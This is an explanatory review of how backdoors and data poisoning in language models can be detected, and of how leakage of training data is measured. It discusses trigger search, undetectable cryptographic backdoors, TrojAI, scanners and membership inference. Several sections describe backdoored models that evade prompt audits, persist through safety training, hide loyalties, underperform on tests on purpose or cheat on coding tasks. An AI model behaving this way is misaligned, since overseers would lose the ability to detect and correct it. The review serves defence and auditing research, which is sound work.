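Red teamers usually choose their prompts deliberately instead of drawing them at random. This finds more faults, but the 0.03% bound no longer applies, because nobody knows how often the chosen prompts would occur in use. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that testers have to rely on rules of thumb about which inputs are relevant, because there are so many possible inputs. They cite this as a reason black-box methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors.

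### Searching for an unknown trigger

A tester could try every possible trigger only if it were very short. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of three-token sequences is:

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10^15

At 1,000 tests a second, trying every three-token sequence would take 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years. A thousand times as much computing power would cut this to 32 years, but adding a fourth token would raise it to 3.2 million years.

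Even these figures are for a tester who knows how long the trigger is, a trigger that works in any conversation, and planted behaviour that is easy to recognise. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists conditions that could form part of a trigger, including dates, languages, several turns of conversation, permission to use a certain tool, and a record in the system's memory. A test environment may not contain the record the trigger needs.

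In other cases the trigger is easier to find than the arithmetic suggests, because many different inputs activate the same backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) notes that the trigger can be a sentence structure or a writing style. A tester is more likely to find such a trigger by chance, but blocking the input that revealed it does little good, since the attacker can write another that fits the same rule.

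A tester who knows what a backdoor does may still be unable to find its trigger. In a 2023 competition, the organisers planted triggers in a language model and told contestants which outputs the triggers produced. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best entries scored about 0.16 for recovering the planted triggers, roughly the same as a simple baseline that sampled sentences similar to the example triggers. Contestants found it much easier to make the model produce the target outputs with other inputs, so a tester can bring out the harmful behaviour without learning which trigger the attacker planted.

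Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a hidden loyalty in models of three sizes in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Auditors who prompted the models found nothing until they knew whom the loyalty favoured, but a monitor that read samples of the training data identified poisoned examples.

### Backdoors with a cryptographic guarantee

Some backdoors provably cannot be detected by any practical test, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company could keep a secret method of changing any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company could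 then sell this service to applicants.

Goldwasser and colleagues' first proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The proof adds a signature check to a model, so that an input containing a valid signature activates the backdoor and every other input gets the model's normal answer. Someone who can query both the original and backdoored models cannot feasibly find an input on which their answers differ. Seeing other people's triggers doesn't help, because each signature works only for its own message.

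The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

An attacker can defeat prompt-only testing without cryptography. A secret phrase of 20 random tokens has 10^100 possibilities, so testers can't feasibly guess it. Cryptography helps the attacker when a tester can also look inside the model or has already seen a trigger. Even with the whole backdoored model, nobody can feasibly produce a working trigger without the secret key. A tester might still notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide.

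A different construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer is a set of random numbers that training does not change. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on honest data but draws the random numbers from a source with a secret pattern. A tester could distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones only by solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

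### How far the proofs apply

In both constructions, the attacker trains the model or controls the program that trains it, which an outsider who contributes a few web pages cannot do. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoned data would probably leave statistical traces that someone with full access could find.

Kaneko proves a stronger limit for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model, so the attack would fail.

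Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as they got more examples, but when the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

Kaneko's result gives a prompt tester little reassurance, because it assumes a defender who has the model's parameters and a supply of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A prompt tester starts with neither. The proof is also about working out the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

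The white-box proofs are also hard to apply to modern language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proofs need a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, a condition pretrained models don't meet. Other researchers have extended the idea to larger networks and language models with a technique for scrambling programs, but that technique remains impractical.

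*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers some deeper networks without that technique. These networks must still have a fixed random first layer, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost identical outputs. The paper also points out that, in the earlier lattice-based construction, even someone without the secret key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the backdoor's own.

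Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the lattice-based version with ordinary scientific software. They found no difference between backdoored and clean models in statistical tests. But the inputs had at most 128 features, and they caution that the underlying problem may not be hard to solve at that size. They also didn't test the backdoor against an investigator who chooses each query based on earlier answers.

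The proofs therefore rule out a general test that could clear any model from an untrusted trainer, but they do not show that an attacker could put such a backdoor in a commercial chatbot. For data poisoning, a tester's main obstacle is still the number of inputs to try.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest remedies that don't depend on finding the backdoor. A customer could demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure and used genuinely random numbers. Another option is to add noise to every input, which can disrupt small alterations, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger alterations.

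### When a developer trains on the failures

When a model fails a prompt test, developers often train it to handle that prompt properly. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether such training removes a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. In one version, the trigger made the model reply with a fixed hostile phrase.

They then gave the models three kinds of further safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates good answers, and in reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for them. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and the model then trains on better responses to those prompts. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the planted behaviour could persist through all three, and adversarial training may have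 taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

Adversarial training can make later prompt tests misleading. A model that has learned its trigger imprecisely may also misbehave on similar prompts, which gives testers a chance to notice a problem. The training can stop the misbehavior on those similar prompts but leave the response to the real trigger intact. The next round of testing then finds fewer failures, although the attacker's input still works.

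Backdoors don't always survive further training, as the poisoning experiments of 2025 and 2026 also showed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports outcomes ranging from complete removal to full persistence. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell by prompting whether the backdoor is gone, because the model may pass the same tests either way.

### Leakage is a matter of comparison

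Testers can usually identify a backdoor once they activate it and recognise the result, but leaked training data can look like any other answer. If a chatbot produces a name, an address and a diagnosis, it may have invented them, combined facts that are widely available online, or reproduced one patient's record. To find out which, the tester has to compare the answer with the training data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, examined what it would take to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a model had trained on a particular record. The central quantity is the false positive rate:

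P(the test flags the record, given that the model trained without it)

To estimate this, a tester needs the record and a score for how the model responds to it, usually the loss. The tester also needs to know what scores the record would get from models trained without it. Researchers can train such models in a laboratory, but outsiders don't know the rest of a large commercial model's training data, and training another copy would cost too much anyway.

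Testers often use substitutes, such as documents written after the model's training ended. Zhang, Das and colleagues show why this comparison is poor, using the example of texts from before 2017 and texts from 2023. The later texts mention 2023 events and dates, so a test could separate the two groups without detecting anything about training.

A test can also mislead when the model behaves unusually on one record. Suppose half of the models trained without a certain record still predict it well, but all of them predict the comparison records badly. A test that flags well-predicted records would wrongly flag this record half the time, but the test's measured error on the comparison records would be zero.

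Average accuracy can hide the problem too. If an attacker checks a million people against a medical dataset containing 100 of them, a test that wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce about 10,000 false matches. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) therefore recommends measuring how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging no more than about 0.1% of non-members. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure.

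Data owners can get sounder evidence if they prepare before training. Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After training, a tester ranks all billion possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the article or anything derived from its number, the real number has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being among the 1,000 with the lowest loss.

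This method needs the model's loss, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. Researchers often call a test "black-box" if it uses only queries and scores, so their results can depend on more access than a chatbot's customer has. Embedding inversion and gradient inversion don't involve the chat interface.

A refusal is also weak evidence that a model has forgotten something. Liu and colleagues showed that post-training can suppress memorised passages and that further training can bring them back. A prompt test measures how well the suppression works on the prompts tried. It can't show what someone could recover by downloading the parameters and training the model further.

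### What prompts can find

Prompt testing has practical advantages. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, notes that prompt attacks need only the public interface, not access to parameters or training data. Outside testers can therefore try the same attacks as an ordinary malicious user. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least this much access, because querying a system gives direct evidence of how the product behaves. Inspecting only the model's parameters could miss a fault in the surrounding software.

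Prompts can also prove that a leak has happened. The extraction studies recovered long passages of books and web pages through ordinary interfaces. Zhang, Das and colleagues consider this sound evidence because a model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage word for word unless it was trained on it. The tester doesn't need a second model for comparison.

Prompting can find planted behaviours too, especially broad ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with a tool that generated many varied openings for the model to continue. No tool that examined the model's internals led to a higher success rate than the second method.

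White-box access therefore does not guarantee a better result. However, several of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary answers, whereas a narrow backdoor would not. The best tool also bypassed the usual chat format, which many commercial products don't allow. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing it.

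In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a contest involving narrower triggers. Entrants could query three backdoored models and record some of their internal activity. The contest also had an easier warm-up model. tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that, by the firm's final tally, about 15 people found the warm-up trigger, three fully solved the first main model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The warm-up trigger was easier to find partly because it worked on a wider range of inputs than Jane Street had intended.

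The contest also produced convincing false alarms. tushard found that harmless-looking changes to one model's instructions made it write less secure password-checking code. The effect was repeatable and looked like a backdoor, but it wasn't the one Jane Street had planted. tushard's best candidate for the second model also worked on the first. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by another entrant, reports partial results from white-box methods after prompting and studying the recorded activity had failed.

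### Red teams with more access

Red teaming can involve more than prompts. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, including "outside-the-box" access to information about how developers built and deployed a system. The table applies their categories to poisoning and leakage.

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can do about poisoning | What the tester can do about leakage |
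|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Try suspected triggers | Look for recognisable memorised text |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or embeddings | Look for unusual shifts in probabilities | Score known records against comparable ones |
| White-box | Parameters, internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Search for triggers mathematically and examine the model's internals | Try to reconstruct data from parameters or recover suppressed text |
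| Outside-the-box | Training data, code and documentation | Inspect the data and trace its sources | Identify real training records and fair comparisons |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that white-box access usually doesn't include the training data. A tester with every parameter might therefore still be unable to check whether a suspicious output matches a real record. Training data alone isn't enough to establish that a poisoning attack worked, since a poisoned document may have had no effect on the finished model.

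Researchers already run exercises with this wider access. Lamerton and Roger describe one in which a red team trained models with hidden objectives and other teams, given different levels of access, tried to uncover those objectives. Methods that examined the models' internals could recover the objectives, but asking the models directly never worked under realistic conditions. Shumaker and colleagues have built an automated pipeline that runs inversion attacks on a model to assess how much it reveals.

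*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations at Microsoft, reports that some organisations' red teaming includes penetration testing of the whole system, while others test only its generative AI features. The paper recommends starting with simple attacks, because real attackers tend to use them and because methods that calculate an attack from a model's parameters take a lot of computation and typically need full access to the model.

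That advice gives the drafters of the ISO proposal a practical reason to focus on prompts and leave out wider cybersecurity testing. But data poisoning and model inversion can affect safety as well as security. The access and methods the drafters chose limit the proposed red teaming.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should state what access they had and which methods they used. Without that information, readers of a report that a red team found no backdoors or leaks can't tell whether the team spent an afternoon prompting the model or fully examined its parameters and training data.

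## How can a model be checked for poisoning?

Prompting a finished model requires less access than any other check, but it misses triggers that nobody thinks to try. Developers can also look for poison in the data before training, train in a way that limits the effect of a few bad examples, and examine the finished model's parameters and internal activity. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups poisoning defences by the same stages. A company that buys a model usually has no influence over the data or training, so it depends on checks of the finished model and on whatever records the developer provides.

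### Checking the data

A provenance record lists where each part of a dataset came from, when someone collected it and how it changed afterwards. It helps most after an incident. If a developer learns that attackers took over a website, they can use the record to find every dataset and model that used the site's pages.

Some curators now publish hashes of their files, which show whether a file has changed since its hash was recorded. But an intruder who can replace a file on a server may also be able to replace the hash next to it. If the curator digitally signs the list of hashes, the intruder would also have to steal the curator's secret key. Developers can sign model files in the same way, which protects customers if someone swaps a published model for a doctored one.

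Like a hash, a signature can't reveal pages that were already poisoned when the curator collected them, so a developer has to filter the data by its content to catch them. Such filtering can work where prompting fails, as Lamerton and Roger found in an experiment with hidden loyalties.

Pretraining data is harder to filter because there is so much of it. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones. Discarding them all would remove only about 1% of the corpus and leave two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that were too few for the gibberish attack by Souly and colleagues. But the developer could not tell from the flags whether anyone had attacked the corpus, because only about one flagged document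 in 4,000 would be poisoned, and a clean corpus would produce almost the same number of flags.

A 99% catch rate is also optimistic, because a filter works best on poison its designers anticipated. A false claim about a company, written in fluent prose, doesn't stand out from ordinary text the way gibberish does. The rewriting that Graf and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

Developers also remove duplicate documents, which saves computing power and reduces memorisation. This limits an attacker who posts the same text many times, because only one copy stays in the corpus. Deduplication does not remove poisoned documents that differ from one another.

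### A guarantee by majority vote

Certified defences prove that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a particular answer, without trying to find those examples. Levine and Feizi published one of the simplest, Deep Partition Aggregation, in 2021.

The developer splits the training data into separate parts, say 1,000, and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding a poisoned example doesn't move any others. For each new input, all 1,000 models vote, and the most common answer becomes the output.

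Suppose the models are classifying an email, and 621 vote for "spam" and 379 for "legitimate". Each poisoned example falls into one part and can affect only the model trained on that part. At worst, that model switches sides, which takes a vote from "spam" and gives it to "legitimate". With k poisoned examples, "spam" is still certain to win if:

621 − k > 379 + k, so k < 121

With 120 poisoned examples, the worst possible result is 501 to 499. One more could produce a tie.

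This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples look like. An attacker who alters existing examples instead of adding new ones may affect two models with each change, because the altered version can fall into a different part of the training data than the original. The same vote then guarantees the answer against only 60 such changes.

The guarantee also applies to one answer at a time. If the models voted 520 to 480 on the next email, it would cover only 19 added examples. The guarantee doesn't show that the answer is correct, and it holds only if the attacker can't tamper with the program that splits the data and counts the votes.

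For large language models, the main drawback is that each model is trained on only a thousandth of the data. The largest models in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion parameters and were trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that data 1,000 ways would leave 260 million tokens per model. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with only 13 million parameters, which could not do the same work. The developer could train 1,000 full-sized models instead, but each would still have too little data, and the service would have to run all of them for every answer.

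Using fewer parts gives each model more data but weakens the guarantee. Even a unanimous vote of ten models protects against only four poisoned examples. Voting also works better for questions with a short list of possible answers than for free text, where 1,000 models might produce 1,000 differently worded replies.

### TrojAI's hidden test models

In 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI to develop ways to detect backdoors, which it calls trojans, in finished models. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from others and can't inspect the training data.

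TrojAI ran as a series of competitive rounds, each with its own kind of model, such as image classifiers or question-answering systems. Teams received a set of models labelled to show which had backdoors, and used them to develop a detection program. They submitted the program to NIST, which ran it offline on hidden models and published the scores. Because the teams never had the hidden models, they couldn't build a detector that just recognised them. This precaution was useful in one 2021 round, when several early submissions from one team did very well on the models the team had been given but poorly on the hidden ones.

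Over the programme, the evaluators trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. Only 194 were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters.

The main score was the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The teams came to rely on two main approaches. In weight analysis, the detector looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's parameters without running the model. For example, if a trigger makes an image classifier label any picture as a speed-limit sign, the classifier has to accept a much wider range of features for that category than for the others. The final-layer weights for that category tend to have an unusually large sum, which a simple outlier test can detect. Other detectors learned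 such differences from many clean and backdoored models.

In trigger inversion, the detector runs the model and searches for an input pattern that activates a backdoor. Despite the similar name, this differs from model inversion, which aims to recover training data. For an image classifier, the detector adds a small pattern to clean pictures and repeatedly adjusts it to move the model towards one particular answer. If a small pattern changes the answer on many different pictures, it may be a planted trigger.

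Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion to have been arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. Neither approach was better in every round, as this comparison of one weight-analysis method with the best trigger-inversion scores shows:

| Round | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
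| Object detection, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Different teams produced the two columns, so small gaps between them mean little. The important result is that weight analysis fell from 0.96 in 2022 to 0.52 in the next year's round of the same task. A buyer who knew only the 2022 result would have trusted a method that was barely better than chance on the newer models.

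### Why good scores did not carry over

A detector trained on example models can learn features specific to those models instead of features that all backdoors share. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the models from the other two. Several that had done well in their own round did poorly in the others, although some teams' later detectors transferred better. Reese and colleagues also report that many detectors still worked when the architecture changed but were extremely sensitive to other details, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters.

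Checking text models is harder still than checking image models. A program can adjust a pixel gradually and measure whether each small change helps, but it can't move gradually from one token to another. It has to try separate tokens, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable.

A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts avoided much of this search with BAIT, a method that looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. A backdoored model has learned that output as a fixed sequence, so when given the first token, it tends to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 starting points, compared with 10^15 possible three-token triggers.

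BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's first round on large language models, but that round had only 12 hidden test models. When the evaluators later tried the round's four best detectors on 12 other models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to random guessing. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge.

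### Clean models that look poisoned

Models can develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors without anyone planting them. A classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, so adding grass to another picture could change its answer. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans" or "natural vulnerabilities".

Natural weaknesses in clean models may help explain why false alarms were a problem throughout the programme. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The figure was 3% or lower in the other three rounds. When several detectors flag the same model, they may all be reacting to the same natural weakness.

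To investigate this, the evaluators searched for small patches that would make image classifiers give a wrong answer. They found such patches for both clean and backdoored models, with broadly similar success rates. Trigger inversion could find one of these patches in a clean model and wrongly flag it as a planted trigger. However, the evaluators did not establish that natural weaknesses had caused the false alarms. The models that detectors often misclassified also tended to have received more training to resist small changes to their inputs, which could have caused errors in other ways.

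A positive result therefore doesn't prove that someone attacked the model. It may still reveal a fault worth fixing, since an attacker can exploit a natural weakness too.

### Microsoft's scanner

Memorisation is a privacy problem, but it can help a defender find a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that extracts memorised training examples and searches them for the trigger. This leaves far fewer possibilities to check than a search of the whole vocabulary.

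The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs using different sampling settings. In the researchers' tests, backdoored models often responded with examples from the data used to plant the backdoor, and reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner then finds text fragments that recur across the outputs.

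Next, it places each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signals:

- **Attention.** This mechanism determines how strongly each token influences the processing of others. Tokens in a trigger interact mostly with one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them.
- **Predictability.** A trigger usually makes the model's output less varied, especially if the planted response is always the same.
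- **Change from normal.** The answer that the model would otherwise have given becomes much less likely.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten highest-scoring fragments and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

A check for poisoning doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though other models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative words could activate planted backdoors, and that moving the trigger within a prompt made little difference.

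Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and on 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed phrase. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on the clean models. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the trigger was present, and the scanner detected five of them. When the scanner missed a model, it either didn't isolate the trigger from the extracted text or didn't rank the trigger among the ten best candidates.

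The 41 models provide less evidence than their number suggests. They differed in size, type and training method, but they all had the same trigger and the same planted phrase. The clean sample was also small. Zero false alarms in 13 tests is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as 21%:

(1 − 0.21)^13 ≈ 0.05

The scanner can search for candidates without knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its final test has to detect a suspicious change in the answers. The researchers' description of the scanner as needing no such knowledge therefore applies only to the search. For the final test, they used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. A tester worried about something else, such as biased financial advice, would need to design another measure.

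Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their fixed-phrase models. In the three model families where it finished within a day, BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of them, and their own scanner did better in all three. BAIT was another detector that did less well on models its developers had not used.

The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't run it on a commercial model that they can only use over the internet. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that developers insert to identify a model as theirs. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

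### Comparing a model with a trusted one

The scanner can find a trigger only if the model outputs some of the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested this assumption on the researchers' own backdoored model and found that only one of 512 sampled outputs related to the planted behaviour. They didn't test the whole scanner, so the result doesn't give a detection rate. But their backdoors respond to the meaning of a request instead of a fixed phrase, so an 88% detection rate for one fixed phrase may be a poor guide to such cases.

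One method compares the suspect model with a public model that the tester trusts. The tester trains the trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs a wider range of prompts through both models and ranks the prompts by how much the models' internal activity differs.

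In one example, the suspect model replied with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the two models on 518 groups of prompts. The group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, which gave a tester a strong hint about the trigger even though those prompts didn't express the obsession that activated the backdoor.

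Another suspect model expressed a political slant only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about policy and prompts claiming an official role both ranked highly, so the method detected each half of the condition separately.

Haselhorst and colleagues report that relevant prompts ranked well above chance for all eight backdoored models they tested. The method also produced strong signals for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests and one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Signals of political censorship in two Chinese models were weaker.

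The results depend on having some prompts close to the trigger. An AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few of the prompt groups because they were close to a trigger. A tester who doesn't know what to look for might leave out the most revealing group. The method also needs access to the suspect model's internal activity, a clean model for comparison and new training for each suspect model. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and caution that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

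The researchers also tested two of the five models from a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organisers had planted in each model a secret string that switched off its refusals. They couldn't recover the string, because an arbitrary string has no related topics for the method to pick up. But requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and other crimes ranked near the top, which suggested someone had tampered with the refusals. This is weaker evidence than the Harry Potter result, because two honestly trained models can also differ in what they refuse. As in the 2023 trojan-detection competition, harmful behaviour was easier to find than the planted trigger.

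### Why removal is uncertain

A developer who finds a backdoor may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. TrojAI's teams tried retraining on clean data, deleting suspicious connections and blocking inputs that appeared to contain a trigger. One method, Selective Amnesia, first retrains the model on randomly labelled examples to erase both its ordinary task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the ordinary task with a small set of correctly labelled data.

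The programme scored these repairs with a measure it called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack success rate removed × share of normal accuracy kept

If a repair cut the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and kept 95% of the model's accuracy, its fidelity would be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. In one image-classification test, deleting weights scored 0.52. Correcting the model's internal activity on each input scored above 0.9, but the backdoor still worked about 7% of the time.

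Developers can calculate this score only if they know the trigger. Without it, they can measure how much accuracy the model lost in the repair but not whether the backdoor is gone. If the model was never poisoned, the repair reduces performance for no benefit. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They argue for more certified methods, because most current repairs rely on rules of thumb that vary between tasks.

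Research on models' internal workings suggests one reason backdoors are hard to remove. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied English-French models with harmless backdoors that made them switch from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, to look for features that became active when the trigger was present. They then disabled those features to see whether the model stopped switching languages.

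Features that detected the trigger often had little effect on the response. In one comparison, the best features for detecting the French and German triggers each scored 0.946, where 1 is perfect. Disabling the selected features reduced switching to French by up to 38 percentage points but switching to German by only 2. With more triggered examples in the data used to train the autoencoder, the reduction for French reached 79 points.

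Antoun and colleagues knew both triggers in advance, which a buyer would not. Similarly, Reese and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did not easily isolate backdoor features without labelled examples. Their linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, worked better, but Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that already activate the backdoor.

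### What a clean result tells a buyer

The checks answer different questions, so a supplier's statement that a model "passed" is useful only if it names the check.

| Check with a clean result | What the buyer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Signature on data or model files | The files are the ones the named supplier released |
| Data filtering and deduplication | The developer removed the material that the filter flagged and the copies it recognised |
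| Partition-and-vote certificate | Up to a stated number of poisoned examples could not have changed this particular answer |
| Weight analysis | The parameters lack the traces the detector found in its example models |
| Trigger inversion or Microsoft's scanner | The search found no working trigger of the kinds it covers |
| Activation-matched finetuning | No group of prompts tried stood out in comparison with the trusted model |
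| Test after removal | The triggers that the tester tried no longer work, or work less often |

To interpret a clean scan, a company also has to combine the detection rate with an estimate of how common backdoors are. Suppose it scans 1,000 models, and ten have backdoors like the fixed-phrase ones in Microsoft's test. At an 88% detection rate, the scanner would catch about nine and miss one. If it raised no false alarms, a clean result would reduce the chance that a model had this kind of backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. A clean result wouldn't change the chance that the model had a kind of backdoor the scanner can't detect.

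If the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, the company would get about 50 false alarms along with the nine real detections. Trigger inversion is more useful than weight analysis here because it produces a candidate trigger that the company can try on the model. Weight analysis gives only a score, so the company would need another method to find out what was wrong.

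## How can leakage of training data be measured and limited?

A model can leak training data even if nobody has tampered with it. A developer can measure the leakage by attacking the model and counting the successes, but this gives only a minimum estimate, because a better attack might succeed more often. A mathematical guarantee can set a maximum that holds against every attack. It helps to use both, because the guarantee depends on correct software and an attack can expose a mistake in that software.

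### Membership inference as an audit

Membership inference is the usual way to measure leakage because the tester only has to decide whether a record was in the training data. Researchers first tried it on medical datasets, and Shokri and colleagues extended it to machine learning models in 2017. Carlini and colleagues describe it as a game in their 2021 paper. A developer trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the tester a record from the training data or a new one from the same source. The tester can query the model and has to say which kind of record it is.

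The simplest way to test whether a record was in the training data is to check the model's loss on it. Training reduces the loss on training examples, so a record with a low loss is more likely to be a member. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 as non-members. The method was right 60% of the time, but it could confidently identify only non-members. The 1% of pictures with the highest loss were all non-members, while only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss were members.

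Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first reliably identifies anyone. Carlini and colleagues prefer a measure that distinguishes the two, the share of members found (the true-positive rate) at a very low false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simple loss method found no members.

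The LiRA attack accounts for the fact that some records are easy for any model to predict. The tester trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and fits a bell curve to each group's losses on that record. The tester then checks which curve better fits the audited model's loss. At low false-positive rates, LiRA correctly identified about ten times as many training records as earlier attacks.

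### Large tests on language models

Running LiRA on language models takes a lot of compute because each comparison model must be pretrained separately. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of these models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each. For each experiment, they collected a set of web documents and trained each model on a random half, so the documents used for training were comparable to those left out.

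When the models saw each document once, as is common in large training runs, the attack had limited success. Its AUC, the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model, with no steady trend in between. Repeating the data raised the AUC. In one model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. At very low false-positive rates, however, the attack sometimes found fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones, which the AUC alone does not show.

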